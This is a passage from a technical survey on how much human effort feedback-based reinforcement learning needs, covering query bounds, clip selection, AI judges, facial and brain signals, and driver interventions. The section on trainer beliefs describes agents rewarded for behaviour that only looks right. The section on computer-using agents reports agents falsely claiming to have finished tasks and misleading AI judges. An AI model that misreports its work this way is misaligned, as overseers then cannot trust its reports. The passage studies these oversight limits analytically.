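A more complex task may require more judgements before the agent learns what the trainer wants, and each judgement may take more time or thought. The number of judgements depends mainly on how complicated the agent assumes the trainer's feedback function could be, while their difficulty depends on what a person can see, follow and weigh up.

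### Counting the answers

Suppose an agent can be in 700 states and has five actions in each, which makes 3,500 state-action pairs. If the trainer considers each pair either good or bad, and the agent assumes nothing about how the pairs are related, then 2³⁵⁰⁰ feedback functions are possible. One good-or-bad answer can at best rule out half of the remaining functions, so no method can guarantee finding the right one with fewer than 3,500 answers.

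A second agent in the same world assumes that the feedback function is a weighted sum of 20 features, like the linear model in TAMER. If it stores each weight with 8 bits, the whole function takes 20 × 8 = 160 bits, so the agent needs at least 160 answers.

Wrong answers raise both minimums. If the trainer is wrong 10% of the time, information theory limits each answer to

1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.53 bits

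The times in the table assume four seconds per answer, which is in the middle of the range for Christiano and colleagues' contractors.

| | Free label for each of 3,500 pairs | 20 weights of 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest answers, no errors | 3,500 | 160 |
| Time | 3.9 hours | 11 minutes |
| Fewest answers, 10% wrong | about 6,600 | about 300 |
| Time | 7.3 hours | 20 minutes |

If the world had a million states instead of 700, the first agent would need at least 5 million answers and the second would still need at least 160. The minimum number of answers depends on how complex the feedback function can be under the model's assumptions, and it grows with the number of states only if the model gives each state its own labels. But if the trainer cares about something that none of the 20 features describes, the second agent can't learn it from any number of answers.

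*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) found that 70 comparisons by people were enough for a simulated car to steer safely and sensibly at a fixed speed, even though a car can be in infinitely many positions.

The minimums in the table also assume that the agent can't predict the trainer's judgements. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) points out that the information in a judgement is limited by how unpredictable it is. A difficult task can therefore need many judgements, because a beginner almost always fails. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the trainer has to watch about 1,000 attempts to see one success. Each judgement then carries at most 0.011 bits, so collecting 160 bits would take at least 14,000 judgements.

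### What the proven bounds depend on

The counting example gives a minimum. Theorists have also proved how many answers are enough for particular algorithms. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of *d* known features and that the trainer compares whole trajectories according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their algorithm needs this many comparisons to find a policy whose expected reward is within *ε* of the best:

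*κ*²*B*²*R*⁴*H*⁵*d*² ÷ *ε*²

*H* is the number of steps in a trajectory, and *B* and *R* limit the size of the weights and features. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of features multiplies the bound by 4, and doubling the length multiplies it by 32. Length matters so much partly because the model allows different weights at every step, so a longer trajectory has more weights to learn.

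The remaining factor, *κ*, depends on the largest total reward *r* that a trajectory can earn:

*κ* = 2 + *e*^*r* + *e*^(−*r*)

This is about 5 for *r* = 1, 150 for *r* = 5 and 22,000 for *r* = 10. As with thumbs-up verdicts on whole trajectories, answers that are nearly certain in advance give little information. If the agent can earn reward at every step, *r* grows with the length of the trajectory, and the bound grows exponentially.

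The numbers of states and actions don't appear in the formula. In Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, the agent first explores without a person to learn what its actions do. It then records pairs of trajectories that differ in ways its earlier pairs did not, and the trainer compares them only afterwards. The agent may still need far more trajectories in a larger world, but the trainer doesn't have to judge those used only to learn what actions do.

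Earlier algorithms did not separate the two jobs. Zhan and colleagues compare theirs with one by Pacchiano and others, whose bound on human answers includes the product of the number of states squared, the number of actions and *d*. For the 700-state world with 20 features, this product is 49 million. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another algorithm whose bound on queries also grows with the square of the number of states. These products leave out constants, so they show how the bounds grow but not how many answers a trainer would give.

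The advantage disappears if the agent has no useful features. If each of the 3,500 pairs has its own feature, *d* rises from 20 to 3,500 and *d*² from 400 to about 12 million.

A newer bound reduces the effect of *κ*. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves that a number of comparisons proportional to *κd*³ ÷ *ε*² is enough. Judging by these factors alone, this bound is lower than *κ*²*d*² ÷ *ε*² whenever *κ* is larger than the number of features. The paper's algorithm is also easier to run because it tries out randomly sampled reward functions, whereas Zhan and colleagues' algorithm must search for the two policies that differ most, which becomes impractical in large tasks.

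Both results are worst-case guarantees, and useful training can take far fewer answers. Christiano and colleagues' experiments, for example, used 700 comparisons per robot task.

Comparing single actions avoids most of the exponential growth. In a second algorithm by Zhan and colleagues, the trainer sees one state and chooses the better of two actions. *κ* then depends on the largest advantage of any action under the best policy. In a ten-step task worth up to one point per step, *κ* for whole trajectories is about 22,000. If the worst single mistake loses one point, *κ* for single actions is about 5. But the trainer has to predict which action would lead to more reward if the agent behaved perfectly from then on, as in TAMER. This counts as one answer in the proof, like a comparison of two finished trajectories, although it could take much more thought.

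### Fast movements, many joints and long recordings

When an agent acts fast, a delay model like TAMER's helps it interpret late scores, but the trainer still has to follow everything that happens. *GUIDE* (2024) found that, among its 50 trainers, those who did better on cognitive tests trained better agents. This is only a correlation, and those trainers may also have been more motivated. Even so, on the two harder games, the agents trained by all 50 people did better on average than an agent that learned without human feedback.

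A body with many joints can be hard to judge even when it moves slowly. Zhang and colleagues note that when a simulated robot has many moving joints and an unfamiliar shape, people may struggle to judge any small part of its behaviour. They consider comparing whole trajectories less demanding, because the trainer can look at the outcomes. Karalus similarly recommends comparisons when states are too complex for people to pick out single points, and methods like TAMER when people can understand each state on its own.

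Comparisons also get harder as behaviour varies in more ways. *DAPPER* (2025) tested simulated robot skills in which the robot had to learn two, four and then six features from comparisons. As the number of features grew, the clips became harder to tell apart and the robot tended to need more queries. With six features, earlier methods produced very few pairs with a recognisable difference. A pair that the trainer can't tell apart takes time to watch and may teach the agent nothing, so the trainer may also have to judge more pairs.

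Long recordings let the trainer see late consequences instead of predicting them, but the trainer must also remember what came before. Suppose a robot puts a box down slightly off balance and the box falls three minutes later. The placement looks fine in a short clip, and a trainer watching the full recording may have forgotten it by the time the box falls.

Proofs usually count a comparison as one query, however long it takes to watch. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), the trainer compares two policies by watching several trajectories from each, since luck can make the worse policy look better in a single trial. The paper argues that this "should not be essentially harder" than comparing two single trajectories, as long as the batches aren't too large. If the trainer watched ten 30-second drone flights from each policy, one answer would require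 ten minutes of video, and the trainer would have to remember how the first ten flights went on average while watching the next ten. The paper does not measure this effort.

### When criteria conflict

One behaviour is often better than another in some respects and worse in others. Suppose a trainer cares about speed, smoothness and keeping a safe distance, and prefers whichever clip is better on two of the three. In the table, higher numbers are better.

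| | Speed | Smoothness | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clip B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Clip C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Clip A beats B on speed and distance, B beats C on speed and smoothness, and C beats A on smoothness and distance. If the trainer always picks the clip that is better on two of the three criteria, they will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because A would need a higher total reward than itself. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these three answers gives all the clips the same reward and predicts each choice with a probability of one half.

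*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) collects separate comparisons for each criterion. It then looks for a policy, or a random mixture of policies, that comes as close as possible to target win rates on all the criteria. The paper applies this to self-driving in a study where 50 people compared five policies, each built from a different reward function, both on individual criteria and overall.

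A question about one criterion is probably easier than a question about all of them, because the trainer doesn't have to weigh smoothness against speed. But with three criteria the trainer has to give three answers for every pair, and somebody still has to choose the target.

### What the trainer believes happened

Trainers judge what they think the agent did, which may differ from what it did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people watching the video thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. The agent then learned from approval for the wrong behaviour.

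Lang and Forré propose that the agent credit each score to the behaviour the trainer believed they saw. If the agent knew that the trainer believed the hand was holding the ball, it could correctly conclude that the trainer likes grasping.

In their model, the trainer judges behaviour by features, each with a weight *w* for how much the trainer likes it. If *f* is the actual strength of a feature and *b* the strength that the trainer believes it has, then

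true value = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …

trainer's score = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + …

The two are equal when the trainer's beliefs are correct. One of Lang and Forré's examples is a coding agent whose reviewer misses a security vulnerability. In a simplified version with invented weights, working code adds 3 points and a vulnerability subtracts 5. All three pieces of code in the table work.

| Code | Has a vulnerability | Reviewer sees one | True value | Score |
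|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | 3 | 3 |
| B | yes | no | −2 | 3 |
| C | yes | yes | −2 | −2 |

Suppose the agent has only the scores for A and B. If it takes them at face value, it infers that vulnerabilities are harmless, because code with one scored as well as code without. If it takes into account that the reviewer didn't see the vulnerability in B, it can infer nothing about vulnerabilities from either score, and any weight on them would fit, including a positive one. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for the differences that the feedback can't settle.

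The score for C resolves it. An agent that accounts for what the reviewer saw calculates −2 − 3 = −5, the correct weight. An agent that assumes the reviewer saw everything has scores of 3 and −2 for code with the same actual features. It averages them to 0.5 and estimates that a vulnerability lowers the score by only 2.5 points. More scores would not correct this. If the reviewer missed nine vulnerabilities out of ten, the average would be 2.5 and the estimated penalty would be only 0.5. Adding reviewers would not help either if they all missed the same vulnerabilities.

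Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the agent can build the feature strengths of every possible trajectory by adding and subtracting multiples of the strengths that the trainer believed they saw. This can take very few judgements. In another of their examples, a child scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons, and the four scores are enough to work out all four weights. As in the counting example, a stronger assumption reduces the number of answers needed. If the designers already know that the weight for scariness is the opposite of the weight for moral lessons, three stories are enough.

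These calculations assume that the child can give exact numerical scores and that the agent knows exactly what the trainer believed. The second assumption is hard to meet, because nobody has a complete list of the features people use, let alone a record of which ones a trainer noticed. Lang and Forré show that a broader model of the trainer's beliefs can replace the exact one if it can express everything the exact one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their work is theoretical and they have not tested this.

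### Judging agents that use computers

Computer-using agents, which operate websites, phone apps and desktop programs, combine several of these difficulties. A run can last 100 steps, and its record contains, for each step, a screenshot, the agent's written reasoning and its action. The agent may also report that it has finished when it has not.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected reliable verdicts on such runs to test AI judges against. The annotators, six computer-science graduate students, first tried out the software. Three of them independently judged each run after going through its whole record, and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided.

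| Stage | Runs |
|---|---|
| Judged by three people | 1,128 |
| All three agreed | 846 (75%) |
| Sent to senior reviewers | 282 (25%) |
| Discarded for quality problems | 109 |
| Kept | 1,019 (440 successes, 579 failures) |

All this took about 800 hours, including a further check of the hardest runs, or about 47 minutes for every run kept. Dividing the 800 hours by the 3,384 first verdicts gives 14 minutes each, though the real average was somewhat lower because the total includes other work. At 14 minutes per answer, the 160 answers in the counting example would take 37 hours instead of 11 minutes. Unlike a trainer who only presses a key, these annotators also graded successful runs and labelled the errors in failed ones.

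Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 83.3% of the time. Sun and colleagues also report a "calibrated" Krippendorff's alpha of 0.797, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The standard formula gives at most about 0.67 for success-or-failure verdicts with that rate of agreement, so the calibration must account for the difference.

If every run has one correct verdict, at least one of the three annotators was wrong about each of the 282 disputed runs. At least 8% of the individual verdicts were therefore wrong, so an annotator working alone would have been right at most 92% of the time on average. Senior reviewers found more mistakes when they re-examined 373 candidates for a set of especially hard runs and corrected 18 wrong verdicts.

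Sun and colleagues then tested 27 AI models as judges. Each read the task, the agent's reasoning and actions, and the last five screenshots.

| | All 1,019 runs | 284 hard runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI judge (Claude Opus 4.8) | 89.7% | 69.7% |
| Average AI judge | – | 52% |
| Weakest AI judge | 69.4% | 31.1% |

The best AI judge scored 89.7%, close to the limit of 92% for one person. The comparison is rough, because the AI judges were tested only on the runs left after the researchers discarded 109 problematic ones. Stronger models have also come out since the test.

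Failures make up 69.7% of the hard runs, so a judge that always answered "failure" would also score 69.7%. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than this suggests, since it recognised about 70% of the successes and about 70% of the failures. The researchers drew most of the hard runs from those the annotators had disagreed on, so people find them hard too.

The AI judges were worse at grading successful runs on whether the agent had kept to what the user wanted and how directly it had worked. When every grade counted equally, the best judge was right about 64% of the time.

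The judges accepted failed runs three times as often as they rejected successful ones, and in two thirds of all errors, a judge passed an unfinished task as complete. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the record lowered the judges' accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, while showing different screenshots changed it by less than half a point. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account, so an agent that wrongly reported success could mislead them, much as the hidden vulnerability misled the code reviewer.

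## Ways to reduce the trainer's work

AI judges can make some judgements in place of people, though those tested on computer-using agents missed many failures. When a person has to judge, designers can choose better questions, reuse each answer, accept signals that are easier to give, or let the trainer take control of the agent. Each of these could reduce the number of judgements, the time they take or the mental effort they require. Researchers usually count the judgements, but many only assume that the effort falls too.

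### Choosing clips by disagreement

Many of the questions an agent could ask are redundant. Comparing every pair among ten options takes 45 answers, but a program that uses earlier answers to pick the next pair can rank the options with at most 25, as long as the person is consistent. The 153 comparisons in Shankar and colleagues' study covered every possible pair.

Christiano and colleagues used their three reward models to choose which pairs of clips to show the trainer. The program draws many candidate pairs, has each model predict the trainer's choice, and shows the pairs on which the predictions differ most. Suppose the models give clip 1 a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning in one pair, and 55%, 50% and 45% in another. The trainer sees the first pair, because either answer will contradict one model's confident prediction.

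Christiano and colleagues call this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made their agents worse. There are several possible reasons. Models that learned from nearly the same answers can share a mistake, and the trainer is unlikely to see a pair on which they all agree. The models may also disagree most about strange behaviour that the agent would soon have stopped anyway, such as a robot getting tangled in its own legs. Or they may disagree about something the trainer can't see in a video, such as the force at a joint. In a later study where a real crowd supplied the answers, several methods of choosing clips did no better than random choice.

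### Questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a question that seems ideal for a robot to ask but that a person can't answer. The robot knows only that its user wants it to reach for plates at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but nobody can see the difference between those speeds.

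Their solution takes the person's uncertainty into account as well as the robot's. They measure both by entropy, which is 1 bit for an answer that could equally well go either way and 0 for one that is certain. The robot asks the question with the largest

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the trainer's own expected uncertainty

To calculate the second term, the robot works out how firmly a trainer would choose under each reward function that the robot still considers possible, then averages the results.

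Suppose the robot estimates that the trainer is equally likely to value speed or caution. The table shows three questions the robot could ask, with invented probabilities.

| Clip A and clip B | Chance of choosing A if the trainer values speed | Chance of choosing A if the trainer values caution | Uncertainty about the answer | Trainer's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
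| 5.1 m/s and 4.9 m/s | 52% | 48% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 m/s and 2 m/s | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Plate arrives and plate breaks | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

Only the second question is worth asking. The robot can't predict the answer to the first because the trainer would be guessing. The third is easy to answer, but the robot would learn nothing from it because it can already predict the trainer's choice.

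An older method, volume removal, looks for the question whose answer should rule out the most candidate reward functions. It scores the first two questions equally. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking the trainer to compare two identical clips is optimal by this standard. They conclude that the method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on some other pair. Ensemble disagreement doesn't have this flaw, since every model gives identical clips a 50% chance.

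Bıyık and colleagues tested the two methods on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 answered questions about a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, and after each one rated how easy it was to choose. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

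The researchers in this study measured effort, at least by a rating of ease, and it fell. But they compared choosing questions by information gain with a method that tends to ask nearly impossible ones. In the tests with simulated users, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing questions at random, and the human study had no random questions. The method also depends on its model of how people choose. If the model overestimates how clearly a person can see a difference, the robot will still ask hard questions.

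### Knowing when to stop

Bıyık and colleagues also give the robot a rule for when to stop asking questions. Each question carries a penalty, and the robot asks only while the best available question is expected to provide more information than the penalty. In the example above, the first question about 8 and 2 metres per second is expected to provide 0.71 bits. If the trainer chooses the fast clip, the robot's estimate of the probability that the trainer values speed rises to 95%, and a second question of the same kind is expected to provide 0.17 bits. After a second matching answer, the expected value of a third question is 0.01 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, the robot therefore stops after two questions.

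Setting the penalty for each comparison is difficult because nobody knows how many bits a minute of a person's attention is worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a smaller penalty to pairs that differed mainly in one feature, which they expected people to find easier to interpret. They set the overall level by trial on simulated users, without measuring any person's effort.

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, also penalise the agent for every reward it asks to see, but they value an answer by how it changes the agent's behaviour. For example, a chess agent gains nothing by asking how good the starting position is, because every game begins there whatever the answer. An agent that tries to learn the trainer's whole reward function may still ask about such situations.

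### Better questions are not always easier ones

A well-chosen question teaches the agent more, but it can take just as much thought to answer. Merker and colleagues tested this with a robot that had already seen some demonstrations of carrying a cup of coffee. The demonstrations might show clearly that it should avoid the laptop but reveal little about how far to stay from the person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards its unreliable estimate for the person, and treats objects such as an apple as irrelevant. Nearly all its remaining uncertainty is then about the person, so when it chooses a question by information gain, it asks about that distance.

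In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13% after five questions, compared with starting from everything the demonstrations seemed to show. In the study with 12 people, the robot again learned significantly more from the same ten questions. But the participants' NASA-TLX workload ratings did not change (*p* = 0.985). Workload fell only when the robot told them which feature to look at, whether or not it had chosen its questions well.

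This help had a drawback, because people who attend to one feature give the robot no information about how to weigh it against the others. In simulations with a single poorly taught feature, robots that gave such explanations learned quickly at first and then got worse. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without help. The participants' rankings of the versions with and without explanations did not differ significantly.

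*CRED* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a method that designs the scene and chooses the robot's paths through it. Twenty-five people compared its questions with those of two other methods, six per method in each task, and found its questions less mentally demanding and easier to evaluate. More informative questions can therefore be easier too, but this seems to depend on what the person sees as well as how much the robot learns from the answer. People saw only six questions at a time, so the study can't show how they would feel after several hundred.

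### Asking only when learning stalls

An agent can also ask fewer questions by choosing when to ask. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025), the agent tracks its own progress and asks for help only if its performance has dropped or has not improved for a certain number of steps. After each question it has to wait before asking another, and it can ask only a fixed number in total.

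They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube. The last column of the table is the agent's total reward minus 0.05 points per question.

| When the agent asked | Success rate | Share of the budget used | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 61% | 0% | 91.1 |
| At random | 100% | 12.6% | 196.6 |
| When progress stalled | 100% | 13.2% | 192.4 |
| At every step | 100% | 26.6% | 198.4 |

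Asking when progress stalled worked as well as asking at every step and took half as many questions. Asking at random worked just as well with slightly fewer questions. Asking at every step scored highest on the paper's measure of reward after costs. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H think random questions worked because the task was simple: the agent only has to learn where on a table to reach. Asking when progress stalls may do better on harder tasks, but they have not tested it on any.

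The trainer was a program that replied with the right action, so the experiment concerns advice, not judgement. The researchers argue that their agent's steady rate of questions avoids bursts that could tire a person, but they did not test this with people.

Counting questions also leaves out the time the trainer spends waiting between them. Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping someone on call to answer without delay is costly. An agent that asks ten questions at unpredictable moments in an hour may take up most of that hour. The timing can also affect the answers. In Coroiu and colleagues' experiment, judgements that people gave on request were less informative about how safe they felt.

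### Using old experience again

Before the trainer sees anything, the agent in *PEBBLE* (2021) explores without a reward and tries to reach as many different states as it can. The first clips then show varied behaviour instead of random twitching, so the trainer's first answers carry more information.

PEBBLE's agent also keeps all its past experience and recalculates the reward for every stored step whenever the reward model changes. A few answers from the trainer can therefore correct the rewards for everything the agent has done so far. Suppose the agent has stored 100,000 steps, and a new batch of answers changes the reward for crouching from 0.5 points to −0.2. Keeping the old labels would teach the agent that crouching is good, so without relabelling it would have to discard those steps and collect new ones. Reusing old steps requires a learning algorithm that can learn from the behaviour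 of earlier policies.

Both techniques aim to reduce the number of answers the trainer gives, but neither changes what the trainer does for each one. Varied clips may still be easier to tell apart than two clips of a robot twitching on the floor.

### Letting a copy of the trainer take over

*GUIDE* trains a neural network to take over scoring from the trainer. For the first ten minutes, the trainer watches the agent and continuously rates its performance by hovering the mouse over a scale. The agent shifts these scores back by a fixed delay (two seconds in bowling, one second in the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek) and adds them to the task's own reward. Meanwhile, the network learns to predict the trainer's score from the agent's state and action. It then supplies the scores for another ten minutes without the trainer.

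The 50 trainers were adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. In bowling, all methods did about equally well. In the other two games, agents taught by the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests reached success rates up to 30% higher than agents that learned from the task's reward alone. They also matched those agents in half the training time. Averaged over all 50 trainers, success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than with a strengthened version of Deep TAMER.

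It is less clear how much the copy of the trainer contributed. The researchers found its predictions sensible on trajectories it had not been trained on, but they don't report any agents that trained without it for the second ten minutes, so some of the improvement in that period could have come from the task's own reward.

A copy also reproduces the trainer's mistakes. Occasional slips should largely average out, since a trainer giving two scores a second gives about 1,200 in ten minutes, but consistent mistakes remain. If a trainer always approves when the agent enters an empty corner, the network will learn to give a high score every time the agent goes there. A trainer who was still watching might notice the agent circling in the corner and change the score. The trainers' standards also probably shifted as they watched, a problem that Pref-GUIDE tries to correct. As the agent improves,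 it reaches situations that the trainer never judged, where the network can only extrapolate from earlier scores.

The researchers write that the copy reduces people's effort and cognitive load. It saves time, because the trainer leaves halfway through. But nobody measured the trainers' workload, and their ten minutes may be more intense than with TAMER, because the mouse position always counts as a score, while a TAMER trainer can stop pressing keys. The researchers consider hovering more natural than clicking, but did not test which is more tiring.

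### Saying which way to go

A trainer who sees a billiards player miss to the right could say "bad shot" or "more to the left". *CueLearner* uses the second kind of cue, which tells the agent in which direction to change its last action, but not how far.

The agent learns a model that predicts the cue for any state and action, and uses it to correct its choices in small steps. If it plans to hit the ball at 40° and the model predicts a cue to go left, it might try 45°, then 50°, and so on until the changes become very small. It makes these corrections only in every second episode, so that it also explores without help. It learns from the task's reward in every episode.

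The researchers compared cues against good-or-bad labels in a simulated billiards game and in a task where a four-legged robot had to reach a goal without hitting anything.

| | Billiards | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cues needed for a clear benefit | 500 to 1,000 | 350 to 500 |
| Good-or-bad labels for the same benefit | 5 times as many | Almost 10 times as many |
| Demonstrated actions for the same benefit | About as many as cues | 50 to 100 |

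Directional cues do better partly because a good-or-bad label is so predictable. In billiards, the researchers counted a shot as good if it was within 5° of the right direction. A random shot has a 10 in 360 chance of that, so the label is almost always "bad" and carries only 0.18 bits of information. A cue that can be "left", "right" or "already right" carries about 1.2 bits, roughly six times as much. In navigation, where the limit was 20°, the ratio is less than three, so this calculation doesn't explain why cues did almost ten times better there.

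Programs gave the cues in these comparisons. For the navigation task, the researchers then supplied 500 cues themselves in less than 40 minutes. The resulting policy steered a real robot through obstacle courses with only minor scrapes. At the same pace, ten times as many good-or-bad labels would have taken more than six hours.

This estimate assumes that a label takes as long as a cue. CueLearner's developers similarly assume that the two take about equal effort, but they did not measure the effort of either. A trainer only has to see the wall to say that a robot is about to hit it, but has to find a better route to say which way the robot should turn. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) warns that, in learning from comparisons, additional types of feedback can speed up learning but increase the person's cognitive load.

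Cues seem best suited to small corrections. When the researchers rotated the readings of the robot's distance sensor by 15°, its success rate fell from 93% to 72%, and 500 cues raised it to 82%. About as many cues taught it to pass obstacles on a preferred side 96% of the time. But in a building with doorways and narrow corridors, very different from where it had trained, cues did not improve its success rate of 68%. When the researchers allowed larger corrections, the rate dropped to 61%. "Left" and "right" also have an obvious meaning for a robot that only chooses a direction, but it would be much harder to say which way to change an action for an arm with seven joints.

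### Reading faces

People often react to a machine without meaning to teach it. For *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Cui, Zhang and colleagues filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi. The taxi earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, so they had a reason to care. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research.

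A neural network then learned to predict from a viewer's face and head movements which of the three events had just happened. To see how hard this was, six of the researchers watched the recordings with the events disguised and ranked the events from best to worst. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, they scored 0.21 on average. The best scored 0.57 and the worst scored below zero. A smile can mean frustration as well as satisfaction.

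The trained network ranked the events significantly better than chance on recordings it had not learned from. It also worked to some extent in a different task, in which a robot arm sorted cans into a recycling bin. When the researchers averaged its readings of 14 viewers, its ranking of eight robot trajectories scored 0.70, which means it put about 85% of pairs in the right order, ignoring ties. A robot with only one user could not average across viewers in this way.

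In a live test, ten new people watched a taxi that changed its behaviour in response to their facial reactions. The taxi earned more than one that drove at random in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven the network ended up favouring a reward function that leads to the best behaviour. But random driving is a low standard, and Cui and colleagues describe the test as preliminary.

Cui and colleagues write that such feedback comes "at no cost to the human", but they did not measure the viewers' effort. Viewers still have to watch the agent, even though they don't have to press keys. In the study, they sat in an isolated room with money at stake and nothing else to look at. Someone cooking while a robot clears the table will look away much of the time and may frown at something other than the robot. Cui and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and also warn that others could use such a system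 to read people's reactions without their consent.

### Reading brain signals

Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, review attempts to use the error-related potential as feedback. This is a brain response that electrodes on the scalp can detect when a person makes or sees an error. The voltage dips 80 to 300 milliseconds after the event and peaks at 200 to 500 milliseconds. The response comes much sooner than a key press and its timing is more regular, so it would be easier to tell which of the agent's actions the person was reacting to.

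The signal is hard to detect amid the brain's other activity. The clear curve that Poole and Lee show for one person is an average over 185 trials, but an agent that learns live has to recognise the signal from a single trial. If good and bad actions are equally common, a detector that is right 90% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits per action, and one that is right 70% of the time provides at most 0.12, so the second would need more than four times as many actions to convey the same information. Even a perfect detector would indicate only that something seemed wrong, not what to do instead.

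The brain's response to an error is automatic, so the trainer doesn't have to decide or press anything. But the trainer has to wear electrodes and watch closely enough to notice errors. The neural-feedback study that measured workload did not compare watching with giving ordinary scores, so it can't show whether using brain signals saves any effort.

### Taking over the wheel

With interventions, the trainer doesn't have to judge the agent while it does well. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, had people supervise a simulated car in heavy traffic. About once a second, the screen showed where the car would go if it kept its current steering and speed for the next ten steps. If this path led to a crash, the person took over with a game controller.

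An intervention contains a comparison, because the person rejected the agent's action and chose another. Suppose the car was about to drive straight and the person steered left. The agent records that steering left is better than driving straight in the current state. It then assumes the same holds in the next four states it would have reached by driving straight, so each step of human driving produces five comparisons. The agent learns from these much as in Contrastive Preference Learning, by making the person's action more likely relative to its own. It also imitates the person's driving directly.

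The extra comparisons cover states closer to the crash, which the agent would otherwise have to visit to learn about. But they are partly guesswork. Steering left may still be right after four steps, but after ten it could take the car off the road. In the researchers' tests, looking four steps ahead worked better than shorter or longer horizons.

Each method in the table trained for 10,000 steps with real people. Cai and colleagues then tested the cars on new roads without supervision.

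| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive Preference Learning | 2,900 | 76% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 3,800 | 36% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 4,900 | 46% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 5,200 | 23% |

Training took 12 minutes with the new method. The human drivers succeeded 95% of the time. An agent that only imitated 20,000 steps of human driving never succeeded, probably because its small errors led it into situations that good drivers don't get into.

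The saving varied between tasks. In tests that used trained programs in place of people, a robot arm learned to wipe a table from 200 steps of expert control, compared with 2,300 for Proxy Value Propagation. For placing a metal ring over a peg, the two methods needed almost the same number of steps, 48,000 and 49,000, though the new one succeeded more often.

Correcting the agent gives up the main advantage of critique, which is that the trainer doesn't have to be able to do the task. Someone who can judge a helicopter's flight but can't fly one could not train it this way. Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. Their five participants were students with driving licences and experience of video games, who practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row.

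The trainer also has to stay alert. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H object that methods of this kind need continuous monitoring, so one person can't supervise many robots. Thrifty-DAgger and Ensemble-DAgger avoid this by having the agent decide when it needs help, but they did worse in the driving test. Cai and colleagues acknowledge the burden of constant monitoring and say that showing the predicted path significantly reduces it, because the person no longer has to imagine where the car is heading. This is plausible, but they report no measurement of cognitive load. They measure human effort by the number of steps the person drove, which comes to about three and a half of the 12 minutes. This leaves out the other eight and a half minutes, when the trainer watched a new path appear every second and had to be ready to grab the wheel.
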